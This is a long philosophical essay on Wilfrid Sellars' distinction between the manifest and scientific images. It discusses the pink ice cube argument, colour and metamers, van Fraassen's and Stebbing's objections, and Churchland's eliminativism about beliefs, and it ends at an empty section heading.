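# Sellars' manifest and scientific images and where human values reside

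## The two images and what sets them apart

In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–89) distinguished two ways of picturing human beings and the world they live in, the manifest image and the scientific image. The manifest image contains persons, animals, rivers and stones, and its persons act for reasons and are responsible for what they do. The scientific image contains things that scientists postulate but nobody perceives, such as particles and fields. Each is meant to be a complete picture of the same world, and Sellars wanted to know how one person could hold both. The distinction bears on values because people describe nearly everything they care about in manifest terms. If the scientific image is the complete one, it isn't obvious where promises, pain or kindness fit into it.

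Sellars first presented the material in two public lectures at the University of Pittsburgh on 7 and 8 December 1960, while he was a professor at Yale. According to Szubka's *Wilfrid Sellars and the Two Images of the World* (2019), the Pittsburgh philosopher Adolf Grünbaum had told Sellars to expect about 400 people, some of them new to philosophy. The resulting essay relies heavily on examples, and Sellars admits more than once that he is using a principle without arguing for it.

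"Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man" opens with the aim of philosophy, which is to "understand how things in the broadest possible sense of the term hang together". "Things" includes cabbages and kings, as well as numbers, duties, finger snaps and death. To succeed would be to know one's way around all of them. Historians know their way around history and chemists around chemistry, but philosophers have no subject of their own and try to see how the subjects fit together. Sellars thinks this is difficult because a modern philosopher starts with two pictures of the whole. He compares combining them to looking through a stereoscope, which shows each eye a slightly different photograph so that the viewer sees a single scene with depth. He calls the combined result the synoptic view. An "image" here is a conception, and the word doesn't imply that what people conceive is unreal. Both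 images are idealisations, in roughly the way that a frictionless surface is.

### Correlation and postulation

Sellars separates the images by method. People working within the manifest image may observe, count and experiment. They may also use statistics and the rules of induction that John Stuart Mill set out in the nineteenth century (change one circumstance, keep the rest fixed, see what follows). But Sellars stipulates, as part of what he means by "manifest image", that they may not postulate imperceptible things to explain perceptible ones.

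Litmus paper illustrates the difference between the two images. Suppose someone dips strips of it into vinegar, lemon juice and soapy water and finds that they turn red in the sour liquids. After testing more liquids and discarding the patterns that fail, she arrives at a dependable rule that litmus turns red in acid. The rule belongs to the manifest image, however carefully she worked it out, because everything in it is something she can see or taste. To explain why the rule holds, Sellars has in mind a theory that relates a thing's chemical composition to the electromagnetic radiation it absorbs and emits. In present-day terms, dye molecules in the paper pick up hydrogen ions from the acid and then absorb different wavelengths of light. Nobody sees the ions, but chemists postulate them because they account for the red strip and much else, and postulating them moves the inquiry into the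 scientific image.

So a good deal of science belongs to the manifest image, which Sellars says is "in an appropriate sense, itself a scientific image". He includes in it the kind of psychology that uses everyday concepts of feeling and thought but requires behavioural evidence before asserting that anybody is in pain. He also grants that real scientists mix the two methods all the time, since a theory may suggest a correlation that no one would otherwise have looked for. On his account, a purely correlational science is a useful fiction.

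The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen (1999), in *The Manifest Image and the Scientific Image*, argues that nothing fits Sellars' definition of the manifest image. Ordinary thinking has always explained visible things by hidden ones, and scientists differ mainly in doing so under stricter control. He adds that Sellars' "images" are themselves postulates, so by Sellars' own rule they don't belong to the manifest image. Part of this criticism fails, because Sellars had already conceded that nobody need ever have lived in a purely correlational world. But a household that blames an illness on an unseen ghost is explaining the perceptible by the imperceptible, which the definition, read literally, forbids. The best reply probably draws on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Wilfrid Sellars* and says that the definition excludes new concepts of *basic* objects. This allows the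 ghost, which is an old kind of object, a person without the usual body, but excludes a hydrogen ion, which is a new kind.

### How the wind stopped acting

That reply depends on a story about where the everyday categories came from. Sellars imagines a starting point, the original image, in which every object is a person. In this image, saying that the wind blew down someone's house implies that the wind acted in one of the ways that persons act. It may have decided to do it for some purpose, in which case someone might have persuaded it not to. It may have acted thoughtlessly, out of habit or on impulse. Or it may have done it inadvertently, in which case a protest might have made it notice in time what it was about to do.

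The manifest image develops as people gradually stop thinking of natural things as persons. First they stop supposing that the wind plans anything. They still credit it with habits (what one can expect of it) and impulses (what one can't), which makes it what Sellars calls a "truncated person". Later, outside poetry, they drop the idea that it has any notion of what it is doing. They still say "The wind blew down the house", but they no longer mean most of what that once implied. Sellars thinks the concept of a cause also began with persons. Originally, one person caused another to do something he would not otherwise have done. That is why people still ask what made a billiard ball change course, but would find it odd to ask what causes a ball on a smooth table to keep rolling in a straight line.

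Sellars thinks that when people stopped regarding trees as persons, their concept of a tree changed; they did not merely give up a false belief about trees. Someone can stop believing that a brick is a doorstop and still mean the same thing by "brick". People could have stopped believing that trees were persons in the same way if that belief had been separate from their concept of a tree. But in the original image, being a tree is a way of being a person, much as being a triangle is a way of being a plane figure, and nobody holds it as an opinion that triangles are plane figures. The change in the concept also changed which questions made sense. A woman who has broken off a branch might think she owes the tree an apology. After the change, it no longer makes sense for her to ask whether the tree has forgiven her or whether the offence was slight, because the tree is no longer someone she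 could apologise to.

Little of this seems to be history. Sellars calls the original image a construct and offers no anthropology, remarking only that something like this depersonalising is a familiar fact. Garfield (2012), in *Sellarsian Synopsis*, complains that most discussions skip the original image, and connects it with research on cognitive development, where one could at least look for evidence. The point about trees and triangles holds whether or not the story is historical, because it concerns what a concept involves. The story also explains why Sellars regards persons as the primary objects of the manifest image, since in the story rivers and stones were first conceived as persons and then stripped of personal traits.

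### Foundation and rival

Sellars concedes that each science that studies human beings has its own picture of them. Theoretical physicists describe a swirl of particles, forces and fields, while biochemists, physiologists and social scientists each describe something different. The scientific image is the single picture that would result from integrating all of these. Nobody has integrated them yet, so the scientific image is even more of an idealisation than the manifest image.

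Sellars wants to integrate the sciences only in a limited sense. Joining biochemistry to physics means identifying biochemical compounds with complex patterns of subatomic particles. Biochemists keep their instruments and procedures. They may even be the only people who can discover the laws these patterns obey, because the behaviour of very complex patterns may bear no simple relation to the behaviour of simpler ones. The identification requires only that every variable biochemistry needs be definable in terms of the variables of atomic physics. Dorato (2023), in *On Sellars' Attempt to Build a Synoptic Image of the World*, argues that the sciences share no single method. That seems right, and it is compatible with Sellars' view, which calls for a single set of entities but allows the sciences to use different methods.

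Each of these sciences gets its evidence through the manifest image. A chemist compares two colours, reads a dial and trusts a colleague's report. The colours, dial and colleague are all manifest objects, and without such objects chemists would have no evidence for hydrogen ions. Yet the finished scientific image would be a complete account that could be the whole truth about its subject. Anyone who accepted it as the whole truth would have to regard the manifest image as a likeness of reality that is useful in practice but, strictly speaking, inadequate. Dorato recalls two older statements of this puzzle. Bertrand Russell noted that science begins with common sense and ends by concluding that common sense is false. In a fragment of Democritus, the intellect says that colour and sweetness are mere appearance and that only atoms and the void are real. The senses reply that the intellect took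 its evidence from them, so if it defeats them it also defeats itself.

If Sellars is right, the senses' answer shows how people arrived at the theory, but not that a world of atoms must also be a world of the manifest kind. Astronomers who believed the Earth was motionless made many of the observations from which others concluded that it moves, and nobody thinks this origin refutes the conclusion. Dorato instead reads Sellars as holding that the two images cannot conflict, because science rests on the manifest image for its evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the text, since Sellars grants the dependence and calls the scientific image a rival in the same sentence.

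Van Fraassen instead disputes the claim that the scientific image is complete. People make this claim only about an ideal science in the long run, and since no one knows what that science will contain, no one knows what the claim amounts to. He says scientists aim at predictive closure, meaning a set of quantities whose present values suffice to predict their later ones. A theory could achieve that and still leave much of the world undescribed. If he is right, the manifest image conflicts only with a philosopher's extrapolation from science, not with science as scientists practise it. Sellars has at most a partial answer. He acknowledges that the scientific image is unfinished, but he needs some claim of completeness for the two images to clash, and his own argument about which image describes what exists relies largely on the example of an ice cube's colour.

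### How things seem, and what people are

Many readers know the distinction from Daniel Dennett's popular book *Intuition Pumps* (2013), which presents it as a tool for thinking. There, as Szubka quotes him, the manifest image is "the world as it seems to us in everyday life", including tables, dollars, songs and free will. Dennett explains it in evolutionary terms. Every organism attends to what matters to its survival, and the manifest image is the human case of this. In a later passage, reproduced in the blog post *Dennett on the manifest/scientific images* (2018), he writes of "the manifest image of each species" and calls it a user-illusion, but he also insists that its contents are real patterns rather than mere fictions.

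Still, this distinction differs from Sellars', as Szubka says, and the essay supports him on at least two points. First, the manifest image includes centuries of criticism, experiment and statistics, and Sellars thinks that much of Western philosophy, from Plato to the analysts of ordinary language, consists of attempts to describe it. It is therefore different from how things strike a person who hasn't thought about them. Second, no earthworm has a manifest image. Sellars says that an earthworm that learns to turn right in a maze has acquired a "habit" only in a metaphorical sense, because only a being that can deliberate can act from habit in the full sense.

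The manifest image is easily mistaken for a first impression of the world, and Sellars partly invites the mistake. He introduces it as the framework in which human beings first became aware of themselves, then has to warn that this makes it sound naive. Dorato finds his several definitions unclear. Even van Fraassen, who knows about the ban on postulation and builds an objection on it, describes the manifest image as the world as it appears to us. Dennett (2011), in *Kinds of Things*, compares Sellars with Columbus, more an explorer than a cartographer. The difference matters for values. If the manifest image were a first impression, any careful inquiry would take us outside it, and "that was cruel" would be in the same position as "the Earth is flat". On Sellars' definition, people can use argument and evidence to get better at using everyday words without postulating anything.

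The outcome also mattered to Sellars because of the tie to self-awareness. He argues that what people think about themselves, unlike what they think about rivers, affects what they are, since having a conception of oneself is part of being human. On his view, thinking requires holding one's thoughts to standards of correctness, relevance and evidence. These standards belong to a whole framework, so nobody could have acquired a first concept on its own and added others later. He draws from this the paradox that human beings could not exist until they had encountered themselves. The framework in which they did so grew into the manifest image. Dorato objects that a sudden leap into conceptual thought fits badly with gradual evolution. The leap does look doubtful as history, and Sellars himself allows that what appears in the manifest image as an irreducible gap is in some sense reducible in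 the scientific one. But a slow beginning would not change how people understand themselves now, as thinkers and agents who can get things right or wrong.

If that self-understanding turned out to be false, we would lose more than we do when a theory about rivers proves false. Sellars writes that to whatever extent the manifest image fails to survive in the synoptic view, "to that extent man himself would not survive". The organisms would still exist, but they would no longer be the kind of being that takes itself to be a person. Spinoza believed that people who came to see themselves scientifically would pass from bondage into freedom, while many others fear the reverse. Sellars postpones that question until he has examined what the scientific image can claim, beginning with physical objects and their colours.

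## Colour and the pink ice cube

The problem about physical objects was famous before Sellars took it up. The astronomer Arthur Eddington gave the Gifford Lectures at Edinburgh from January to March 1927 and published them in 1928 as *The Nature of the Physical World*. In the introduction, which MacTutor's *Arthur Eddington's 1927 Gifford Lectures* reproduces, he sits down to write at "my two tables". He has known one since childhood, and it is extended, fairly permanent, coloured and above all substantial. The other, his scientific table, is mostly empty space, with rushing electric charges that take up less than a million-millionth of its bulk. The charges hold up his paper by repeatedly striking its underside. Both tables serve equally well for ordinary purposes, but if the house caught fire, only the scientific one would turn into smoke in a way he could understand. He says physics has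 convinced him that the scientific table is the only one "really there".

The British philosopher Susan Stebbing replied to Eddington in *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Susan Stebbing* (2017) quotes the passage that provoked her best-known argument, in which Eddington writes that a plank "has no solidity of substance" and that stepping on it is like stepping on a swarm of flies. Stebbing answers that "solid" means having the sort of properties planks have, so anyone who says that planks aren't solid has rejected the examples that gave the word its meaning. She also thought it absurd to ask how the two tables are related, because the question assumes that there are two. *The Philosopher Versus the Physicist*, which draws on the minutes of a talk Eddington gave in reply, reports her complaint that he sometimes treats the familiar table as the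 illusion and sometimes the scientific one as the shadow.

Eddington gave that talk to the Moral Sciences Club in Cambridge on 10 November 1938. He said that he had a familiar chair and a scientific chair, while Stebbing had a familiar chair and a "NOT-chair". He asked why the London Passenger Transport Board had consulted physicists about its bus seats if physicists weren't concerned with chairs. The example seems to help Stebbing more than him, because the Board wanted advice about the seats its passengers sat on, and there was only one set of seats. Eddington had once spoken of two worlds, but by then he preferred to speak of two stories.

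Stebbing is right about "solid". When physicists found out why a plank holds a person up, they explained its solidity and gave nobody a reason to deny it. Colour is harder to explain in this way. "Crimson" gets its meaning from roses much as "solid" gets its meaning from planks. But although particles that exert forces on one another can jointly resist a foot, it is much less clear what colourless particles could jointly do that would amount to being crimson.

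### Three ways to fit the table to the particles

*Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* sets out three views of how manifest objects relate to systems of imperceptible particles. First, manifest objects may be identical with these systems, in the simple way a forest is identical with a number of trees. Second, manifest objects may be the only real ones, and talk of particles a symbolic device for dealing with manifest objects. Third, manifest objects may be appearances to human minds of a reality made up of systems of particles. Sellars defends the third view. He grants that able philosophers have held the second, but gives it little space.

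Sellars answers an objection that he traces to G. E. Moore, the Cambridge defender of common sense. The objection is that we know there are chairs, and chairs by their nature have perceptible qualities, so they can't be appearances of things that have none. Sellars agrees that within the manifest image it is as absurd to call a visible object colourless as to say that a triangle has no shape. But he is asking whether the whole framework of coloured objects is the best account of what exists, not correcting a belief about chairs, and an argument that uses the framework can't settle that question. The same answer would work against Stebbing if she meant her point about "solid" to show that the familiar table is ultimately real.

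People get around very well by thinking in terms of coloured objects, which might be evidence that the objects are real. Sellars replies that the similarities and differences among manifest objects match those among systems of particles closely enough to explain this success. A map can be useful for the same sort of reason without sharing any of the landscape's colours. One could also use manifest objects to explain the success of particle theories. In a footnote, Sellars calls the apparent symmetry between the two explanations an illusion and refers the reader to another essay for the reasons.

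### Why a ladder is harmless

At first sight the identity option looks fine. A ladder is a system of pieces of wood, and none of the pieces is a ladder. Nobody finds this puzzling, because for the system to be a ladder just is for the pieces to have certain shapes and sizes and to stand in certain relations. Sellars' example of something that resists this treatment is a pink ice cube, and his argument can be put in five steps:

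1. Suppose that the ice cube is, in a strict sense, a system of particles.
2. Every property of such a system consists in its parts having certain qualities and standing in certain relations.
3. The particles have no colour.
4. Pink is homogeneous. Every region of the cube, however small, presents itself as pink, so pink doesn't consist of anything that isn't pink.
5. So the system of particles isn't pink, and the pink cube is not that system.

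Few people dispute that the particles are colourless. Eddington admitted that he always pictured an electron as a tiny, hard, red ball, and he called the colour absurd. Physicists attribute mass, charge and spin to electrons, and adding a colour would contribute nothing to their explanations.

Sellars says he is not defending the principle in step 2, but it needs a defence. A believer in strong emergence would reject it and say that some arrangements of matter have new properties beyond those of their parts. A banknote presents a simpler difficulty, because its worth depends on what people will do with it and so doesn't consist in the qualities and arrangement of its fibres. Even the ladder is a less clear example than Sellars suggests, since the same pieces of wood in the same arrangement could be a trellis. The principle needs to be limited to properties that a thing has regardless of what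 lies outside it.

On a view usually associated with John Locke, being pink is being disposed to look pink to people in ordinary light. Pinkness would then be a relation between the cube and its viewers, and a cube made of colourless particles can certainly stand in that relation. Sellars would answer that the manifest image doesn't treat colour this way, and he seems to be right, since people see the pink as spread through the ice and not as a power to affect them. The view also defines being pink in terms of looking pink, so it moves the difficulty from the cube to the viewer.

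The claim about homogeneity is the weakest step as it stands. Van Fraassen suggests crushing the cube. The heap is still pink, but each fine piece looks white or colourless when separated from the rest. He lists two possible responses. The pieces may be pink collectively but not individually, or they may have existed only potentially while the cube was whole, so that the actual cube was pink throughout. Neither response includes the size at which the colour disappears, and nothing in everyday thought about ice settles it. The experiment falls within the manifest image because it needs only a hammer and good eyesight. It suggests that people who think of the cube as pink at every scale are going beyond anything they have seen.

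There is a general reason to doubt that the ice cube's pink is as continuous as it looks. A printed photograph consists of separate dots of ink, but from arm's length it shows a smooth grey sky. Viewers fail to see the gaps, which is different from seeing that there are none. A glass of water looks just as continuous as the ice cube, and people learned without much trouble that it consists of molecules. A defender of the identity option can likewise say that the cube is pink at the scale at which people look at it, and only appears to be pink at every smaller scale.

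### The problem comes back in the brain

This answer does not explain the smooth look itself. Descartes and other interpreters of the new physics had moved colour out of physical things and into the minds of perceivers. But if sensations are processes in the brain, and the brain is a system of particles, the ice cube argument applies to sensations too. Sellars has Descartes raise the worry that, if the sensations into which we moved the perceptible qualities are really just particles interacting, we have removed those qualities from the world altogether. It would then be unintelligible how anything could even appear coloured.

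An expanse of colour divides endlessly into regions that are themselves expanses of colour. The state of a group of neurons also has regions, and some of them are states of smaller groups, but the division soon reaches single neurons, and the state of one neuron is not the state of a group. The same problem arises at the biochemical level, since molecules are also separate things. Sellars thinks thoughts escape the problem because people conceive of a thought by the role it plays, whereas they conceive of a sensation by its quality. A "blue and triangular sensation" gets its name from the blue, triangular surface that normally causes it, and the blueness is supposed to carry over to the sensation.

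Sellars calls the result an antinomy. Either the neurophysiologists' picture is incomplete and they will have to add homogeneous "sense fields" that somehow affect the cortex, or it is complete and sensory qualities don't exist anywhere in space and time. He is also dissatisfied with a dualism in which sensations merely run alongside brain processes, because sensations are meant to explain why there even seem to be coloured objects, while the scientific image is supposed to explain everything on its own.

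Sellars responds by questioning whether particles are basic. Physicists might come to treat them as singularities in a continuous space-time, which would be more basic and not itself made of particles. Describing this continuum as interacting particles would lose nothing important in stones and gases, but in a living nervous system it would leave out sensory qualities. These would be a further dimension of the underlying process, present only when the process is complex in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Sellars explains this with a distinction he drew with the psychologist Paul Meehl. Something is physical₁ if it belongs to the network of space and time, and physical₂ if it can be defined in the terms needed to describe the universe before life appeared. Sensory qualities would be physical₁ but not physical₂. They would be part of nature, and a complete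 physics would have to include them among its basic terms.

The first half of the proposal has held up fairly well. Quantum field theorists treat particles as excitations of fields, so few physicists would now say that the world consists of tiny grains. But a smoothly varying field is no more pink than a swarm of electrons. Continuity removes an obstacle to including colour in physics but doesn't supply the colour itself, so Sellars has to add the sensory qualities as a new primitive.

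If the new primitive affects what neurons do, neurons should sometimes behave in ways that the physics of lifeless matter doesn't predict, but physiologists have found no such behaviour. If it doesn't affect them, it can't help explain why anyone says "That's pink", and Sellars has kept the fault he found in dualism. He was right that the scientific image was unfinished, and it still is, but he offered no reason from physics or physiology to expect this primitive to complete it.

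### Representing a smooth expanse

Another reply avoids new physics by denying that anything in the brain has to be homogeneous. The sentence "The wall is white all over" represents a wall as uniformly white, though the sentence consists of separate black letters. An experience might similarly represent the ice cube as pink in every part without having pink parts, or any parts that match the cube's. Intentionalists, also called representationalists, hold that what an experience represents determines its character. On their view, looking for pink in the cortex is the same mistake as looking for wetness in the word "water".

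This seems to me decisive, or nearly so, against the argument about neurons. That argument infers how the presenting state must be structured from how the cube is presented, and the sentence about the wall is a counterexample to that kind of inference. To reach its conclusion, the argument would need the further premise that sensations represent pink by being pink or by having a property very like it.

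Sellars had such a premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished in later work between seeing *that* the ice cube is pink and seeing its "very pinkness". He says that something that is somehow a cube of pink is present to the viewer, in a way that goes beyond her believing that it is there. The entry notes that this is incompatible with intentionalism. His view has force because a look at the cube and an accurate report of its colour both represent it as pink, but you see pink only when you look at the cube.

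To explain the difference, the intentionalist can point out that vision represents far more detail than a sentence does, tracks the object from moment to moment, and guides the hand. Philosophers still dispute whether that accounts for everything or leaves out the pinkness, and I doubt that the ice cube can settle the question. But the dispute is no longer about grain, because someone convinced that the pinkness is left out would be just as convinced if the brain were perfectly continuous. The appeal to homogeneity therefore doesn't turn a vague sense that something is missing into a precise argument, as it was supposed to.

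### Colours as reflectances

If nothing in the head has to be pink, there is less reason to deny that the ice cube itself is. Colour physicalists hold that it is, usually by identifying colours with surface reflectances. A surface's reflectance is the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. A ripe tomato reflects little of the short-wave light that falls on it and much of the long-wave light, by day and by night, whether or not anyone is looking. This reflectance results from the chemistry of the tomato's skin, so it satisfies Sellars' principle about parts and wholes just as the ladder does. Because an ice cube lets light through, physicalists must also include transmitted light in their account of its colour.

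The physicalist must give up homogeneity, since a single molecule has no reflectance in the sense that a tomato skin does. This matters little if the comparison with the photograph of the sky was fair.

Metamers are a more serious difficulty. These are surfaces with different reflectances that look exactly alike in a given light. They exist because the human eye keeps very little of the information that reaches it. Daylight vision relies on three types of cone cell. For each type one multiplies, wavelength by wavelength, the strength of the light *E*(λ), the reflectance of the surface *R*(λ) and the sensitivity of the cone *s*(λ), and then adds up the results:

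response = ∫ *E*(λ) *R*(λ) *s*(λ) dλ

The eye reduces a surface's whole curve to three numbers, one for each type of cone. Many different curves give the same three numbers, and surfaces with those curves match. If the light changes, *E* changes and the surfaces may no longer match, which is why a jacket and trousers that match under shop lamps may clash in the street.

So being a particular shade of pink can't be the same as having one particular reflectance. Physicalists usually respond by identifying each colour with a class of reflectances that people with normal vision can't tell apart in a standard light. The cube would belong to its class even if everyone were asleep. But only human vision gives us a reason to group the members together. They needn't have similar curves, or belong to surfaces with similar chemistry. Many birds have four types of cone and would sort the same surfaces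 differently. A physicist who had measured every reflectance but knew nothing about human vision would have no reason to put these ones together.

Metamers show that colour words group things in a way that depends on human beings, so the identity option works only if it includes a description of the viewer. Some philosophers conclude from metamers that colours aren't real, but that seems too strong. The class of things poisonous to human beings is just as miscellaneous from a chemist's point of view, and arsenic is still poisonous.

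### Van Fraassen's refusal

All of this assumes that there are two images to reconcile, which van Fraassen denies. He asks what a phrase such as "the world as it appears to us" refers to. If it refers to the world, then so does "the world as science describes it", and the two phrases name one thing. If it refers to something else, Sellars has brought in entities that he would reject. The argument works against anyone who takes the images to be extra worlds, or who says, with Eddington, that there are two tables. It is weaker against Sellars, for whom an image is a conception, because two conceptions of one world can conflict, just as two witnesses can give contradictory accounts of one accident.

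Van Fraassen also denies that the scientific image is as precise as its admirers claim. Galileo would have identified the shape of a beer glass with a geometrical figure, but it is unclear which one. Descartes allowed only those points that a finite construction could reach, while Pascal insisted that a line contains infinitely many. In the twentieth century Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed to ignore any difference between regions that has no volume. No experiment can distinguish between these descriptions. He concludes that vagueness is a matter of degree in both images, so our inability to say where the ice cube's pink stops is no objection to it. The point about vagueness is fair, but adopting a different geometry would not make molecules pink.

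On van Fraassen's account, physicists left colour out because Galileo limited himself to a few measurable qualities, after his predecessors had invented new properties too freely. This restriction was good discipline, but provisional. Physicists lengthened the list whenever it proved too short, as Newton did when he added dynamic quantities such as force to Descartes' purely geometrical ones. A quality they leave out may later turn out to be reducible to those on the list, or they may add it to the list, or they may discover something new to which it reduces. Sellars proposes adding sensory qualities to the list, so he and van Fraassen are closer on this question than their rhetoric suggests. Until the question is settled, though, van Fraassen sees only an unsolved problem where Sellars sees a clash.

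This reflects van Fraassen's general view of science, which he calls constructive empiricism. Information Philosopher's *Bas van Fraassen* quotes the definition from his book *The Scientific Image* (1980), on which accepting a theory "involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate". A theory is empirically adequate if what it implies about observable things is true. Someone can therefore use the theory of molecules every day and remain agnostic about whether molecules exist. On Sellars' second option, talk of particles is a symbolic device. *Constructive Empiricism* (2023) explains that van Fraassen instead takes the core statements of a theory literally but holds that one needn't believe them.

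If van Fraassen is right, nobody has to accept a premise the ice cube argument needs, that the cube is a system of particles. Realists have attacked his view from the beginning. *Images of Science* (1988) reviews a volume in which ten of them argue that scientists do discover the realities behind appearances. In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, van Fraassen identifies two distinctions that his critics challenge, one between observable and unobservable things and the other between accepting a theory and believing it.

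Sellars' own realism challenges both. On the first, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that what people can observe depends on their training and instruments. A practised physicist sees an alpha-particle track in a cloud chamber as directly as a child sees a dog. Van Fraassen could reply that the physicist sees a line of droplets and still infers the particle. The realist has a better case on the second. The Boyle–Charles law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and it works well until the gas is very hot, very cold or highly compressed. If a gas consists of molecules that take up room and attract one another, this explains why the law holds as well as it does and why it fails where it does. The van der Waals equation corrects the law on that basis. Someone who stops at the observations can record both facts but can't explain why they go together.

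Van Fraassen is willing to accept that, and asks why we shouldn't admit that some regularities have no explanation. His position is logically consistent, but it has a drawback, since chemists who took molecules seriously went on to predict a great deal that nobody had observed. Most people who work with ice, pigments or retinas believe in molecules for this kind of reason, and they still face the question about pink.

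### Things prized for how they look

Stebbing answered Eddington by describing how she walks into her own study. She stumbles against the table, takes a rose from a bowl and writes, "I rejoice in the beauty of the graded shading of the crimson petals". Eddington didn't deny such pleasures. He thought mind turned the physicist's symbols into a world of beauty and purpose, as well as suffering and evil.

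Much of what Stebbing enjoyed survives on any of Sellars' three options. The shading is a pattern of differences across the petal, and real differences in pigment correspond to it. Whether the crimson survives depends on what colours are. If they are classes of reflectances, the rose is crimson and she was right about what she admired. If the rose is only an appearance of colourless particles, she was wrong about where the colour was, though she did see something crimson in whatever sense sensations are crimson. Her pleasure would still have had an object, but not where she took it to be. It would have had no object only if sensory qualities exist nowhere at all, as one half of Sellars' antinomy holds, and few people have been able to believe that while looking at a rose.

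Metamers provide a practical example. Suppose a restorer fills a loss in an old painting with a modern pigment whose reflectance differs from the original's. The repair is invisible in the studio but shows as a patch under the gallery's lamps. Someone who had asked the restorer to preserve the reflectance would have been dissatisfied from the start, while someone who cared about how the picture looked would have had no complaint until the lamps changed. To know what the second person wanted, we would need to know which lamps would light the picture and whose eyes would see it, and neither of these is a fact about the paint.

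## Beliefs, desires and purposes

Sellars expected thoughts to fit into the scientific image more easily than colours, because people conceive of a thought by its role and not by its quality. A novelist shows what is going on in a character's mind by quoting the character's thoughts, much as she would quote a remark. In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, Sellars takes this as a clue that people ordinarily conceive of a thought as something inside a person that resembles speech and that speech can express. A woman who is aware of thinking that it's cold outside knows that something is going on in her which the sentence "It is cold outside" would properly express, but she doesn't know from this awareness what it is made of.

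### Chess by telegraph

Suppose we are following a chess game in a foreign country by telegraph, and the first report is that White has played P-K3 and Black P-QB3 (two pawn moves, in the notation of Sellars' day). We know what has happened, even if we don't know whether the pieces are ivory or bottle tops, or whether the board hangs on a wall. The pieces must have some shape and size, but we think of these only as allowing the players to make moves that correspond to moves on our board.

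Sellars suggests that our concept of a thought is abstract in the same way. Thoughts relate to one another, and to the circumstances in which they occur, roughly as sentences do. If neuroscientists found brain processes related in this way, those processes could be the thoughts, with no quality left over to explain. He calls identifying thoughts with brain processes more straightforward than identifying tables with systems of particles.

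His other comparison is with germs. Someone might first think of the cause of a disease as a substance that multiplies like a colony of rabbits but is too small to see. Enough of it in a body produces symptoms, and it spreads from person to person. This idea doesn't specify what germs are in themselves, so when people with microscopes found bacilli that behaved this way, they could conclude that germs were bacilli. Descartes would have objected that we had a clear idea of thinking before anyone suspected that the brain was involved. Sellars answers that people also knew what tables were before they had heard of particles, and Descartes saw no difficulty in that case.

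The account works better for beliefs than for desires. A thirsty man's desire for water has a role, since it leads him to go to the tap, but it also involves a dry mouth and a feeling of urgency. Sellars would class these as sensations, and they raise the same problem he had with pink.

The argument also has a gap, because describing something by its role doesn't guarantee that anything plays the role. Physicians once described miasma as a vapour that rose from rotting matter and caused fevers, but later research found no such vapour. Sellars claims only that there is no barrier in principle to identifying thoughts with brain processes, so it remains possible that beliefs, like miasma and unlike germs, will turn out not to exist.

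### Churchland and the alchemists

Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, argues that beliefs and desires may well have no place in a mature science of the mind. He first claims that everyday psychology, or folk psychology, is a theory with laws, though people rarely state them. One law is that anyone who fears that something is true wants it not to be true. Another is that anyone who wants a result, believes that a certain action will produce it and is able to act will do so, unless she has conflicting desires or prefers another way of getting it. Churchland compares "believes that *p*" with the physicist's "has a mass of *n* kilograms". The first takes a proposition and the second a number, and the laws in each case depend on relations between the propositions or the numbers.

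If folk psychology is a theory, it can be false. Introspection doesn't rule this out, because on this view a person who reports her own beliefs is applying the theory to herself. People once felt as sure that they could see the sphere of the stars turning overhead as we feel that we can observe our own beliefs.

Churchland then asks how good a theory folk psychology is. People can't use it to explain sleep, mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, or how anyone catches a ball on the run, and it does little to explain how memory retrieves what is relevant. It fails even more badly with learning, which folk psychologists treat as acquiring and storing beliefs, because an infant must first learn how to do that. He also says the theory has stagnated, since we are hardly better than Sophocles at explaining behaviour in its terms. People now apply it to fewer things than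 they once did, having used it to explain even the wind and the sea. Sellars describes this narrowing as a refinement of the original image, but Churchland sees it as a long retreat. Finally, the theory's categories don't connect with those of physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience, which do connect with one another. He compares it to alchemy when modern chemistry was taking shape. He concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

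The failures in this list aren't equally damaging. Nobody offered beliefs and desires as an explanation of sleep, and a theory isn't false because it leaves other things unexplained. The complaint about stagnation overlooks some changes, such as the idea of unconscious wishes, which many people now use without having read Freud. The lack of connection with neuroscience is more serious, but a follower of Sellars will reply that beliefs needn't correspond to any neat category of brain state, just as castling in chess doesn't correspond to any particular material.

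Churchland shows how an alchemist could have said the same. Alchemists explained the behaviour of substances by four spirits, which they named mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac. Faced with the new chemistry, an alchemist could have declared that "ensouled by mercury" only named a role. Anything that shines, melts when heated and combines with other substances in the right ways would then count as ensouled by mercury, whatever it was made of. He could have kept his theory this way, but it would still have been a bad one. Churchland's argument seems right, so the telegraph analogy can't settle whether beliefs exist.

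A defender of folk psychology can point out that it works. Churchland concedes that people predict one another remarkably well, but he suspects that they apply the theory where it happens to succeed and force their interpretations where it doesn't. Alchemists also got results, but more from skills learned as apprentices than from any insight in their theory.

That explanation is hard to extend to people. If a stranger writes that she will be on the 9.40 train next Thursday, someone who goes to meet it can predict, days in advance and to within a few metres, where her body will be. He has no practical experience of her, so he relies on the assumption that she means what she wrote and will do what she intends. Churchland needs another explanation of why this works so often, and he offers only a sketch, in which a sentence that someone would assert is a one-dimensional projection of a much more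 complex brain state, like a shadow on a wall. But if these projections are informative enough to support such predictions, our ordinary understanding of beliefs got something right.

Others object that the denial of beliefs refutes itself. They argue that a statement means something only if it expresses a belief and an intention to communicate, so if Churchland is right, his own statement is meaningless. He replies that the objection assumes the theory of meaning he rejects, and he uses an analogy from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, someone could have argued that anyone who denies the existence of vital spirit must have none and is therefore dead, so his words mean nothing. The analogy defeats the simple version of the objection. However, biologists eventually explained how a body could be alive without vital spirit, whereas Churchland has no comparable account of how someone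 could assert that folk psychology is false without believing it, and in one of the futures he imagines, people use strings of symbols that are neither true nor false.

### Patterns and short descriptions

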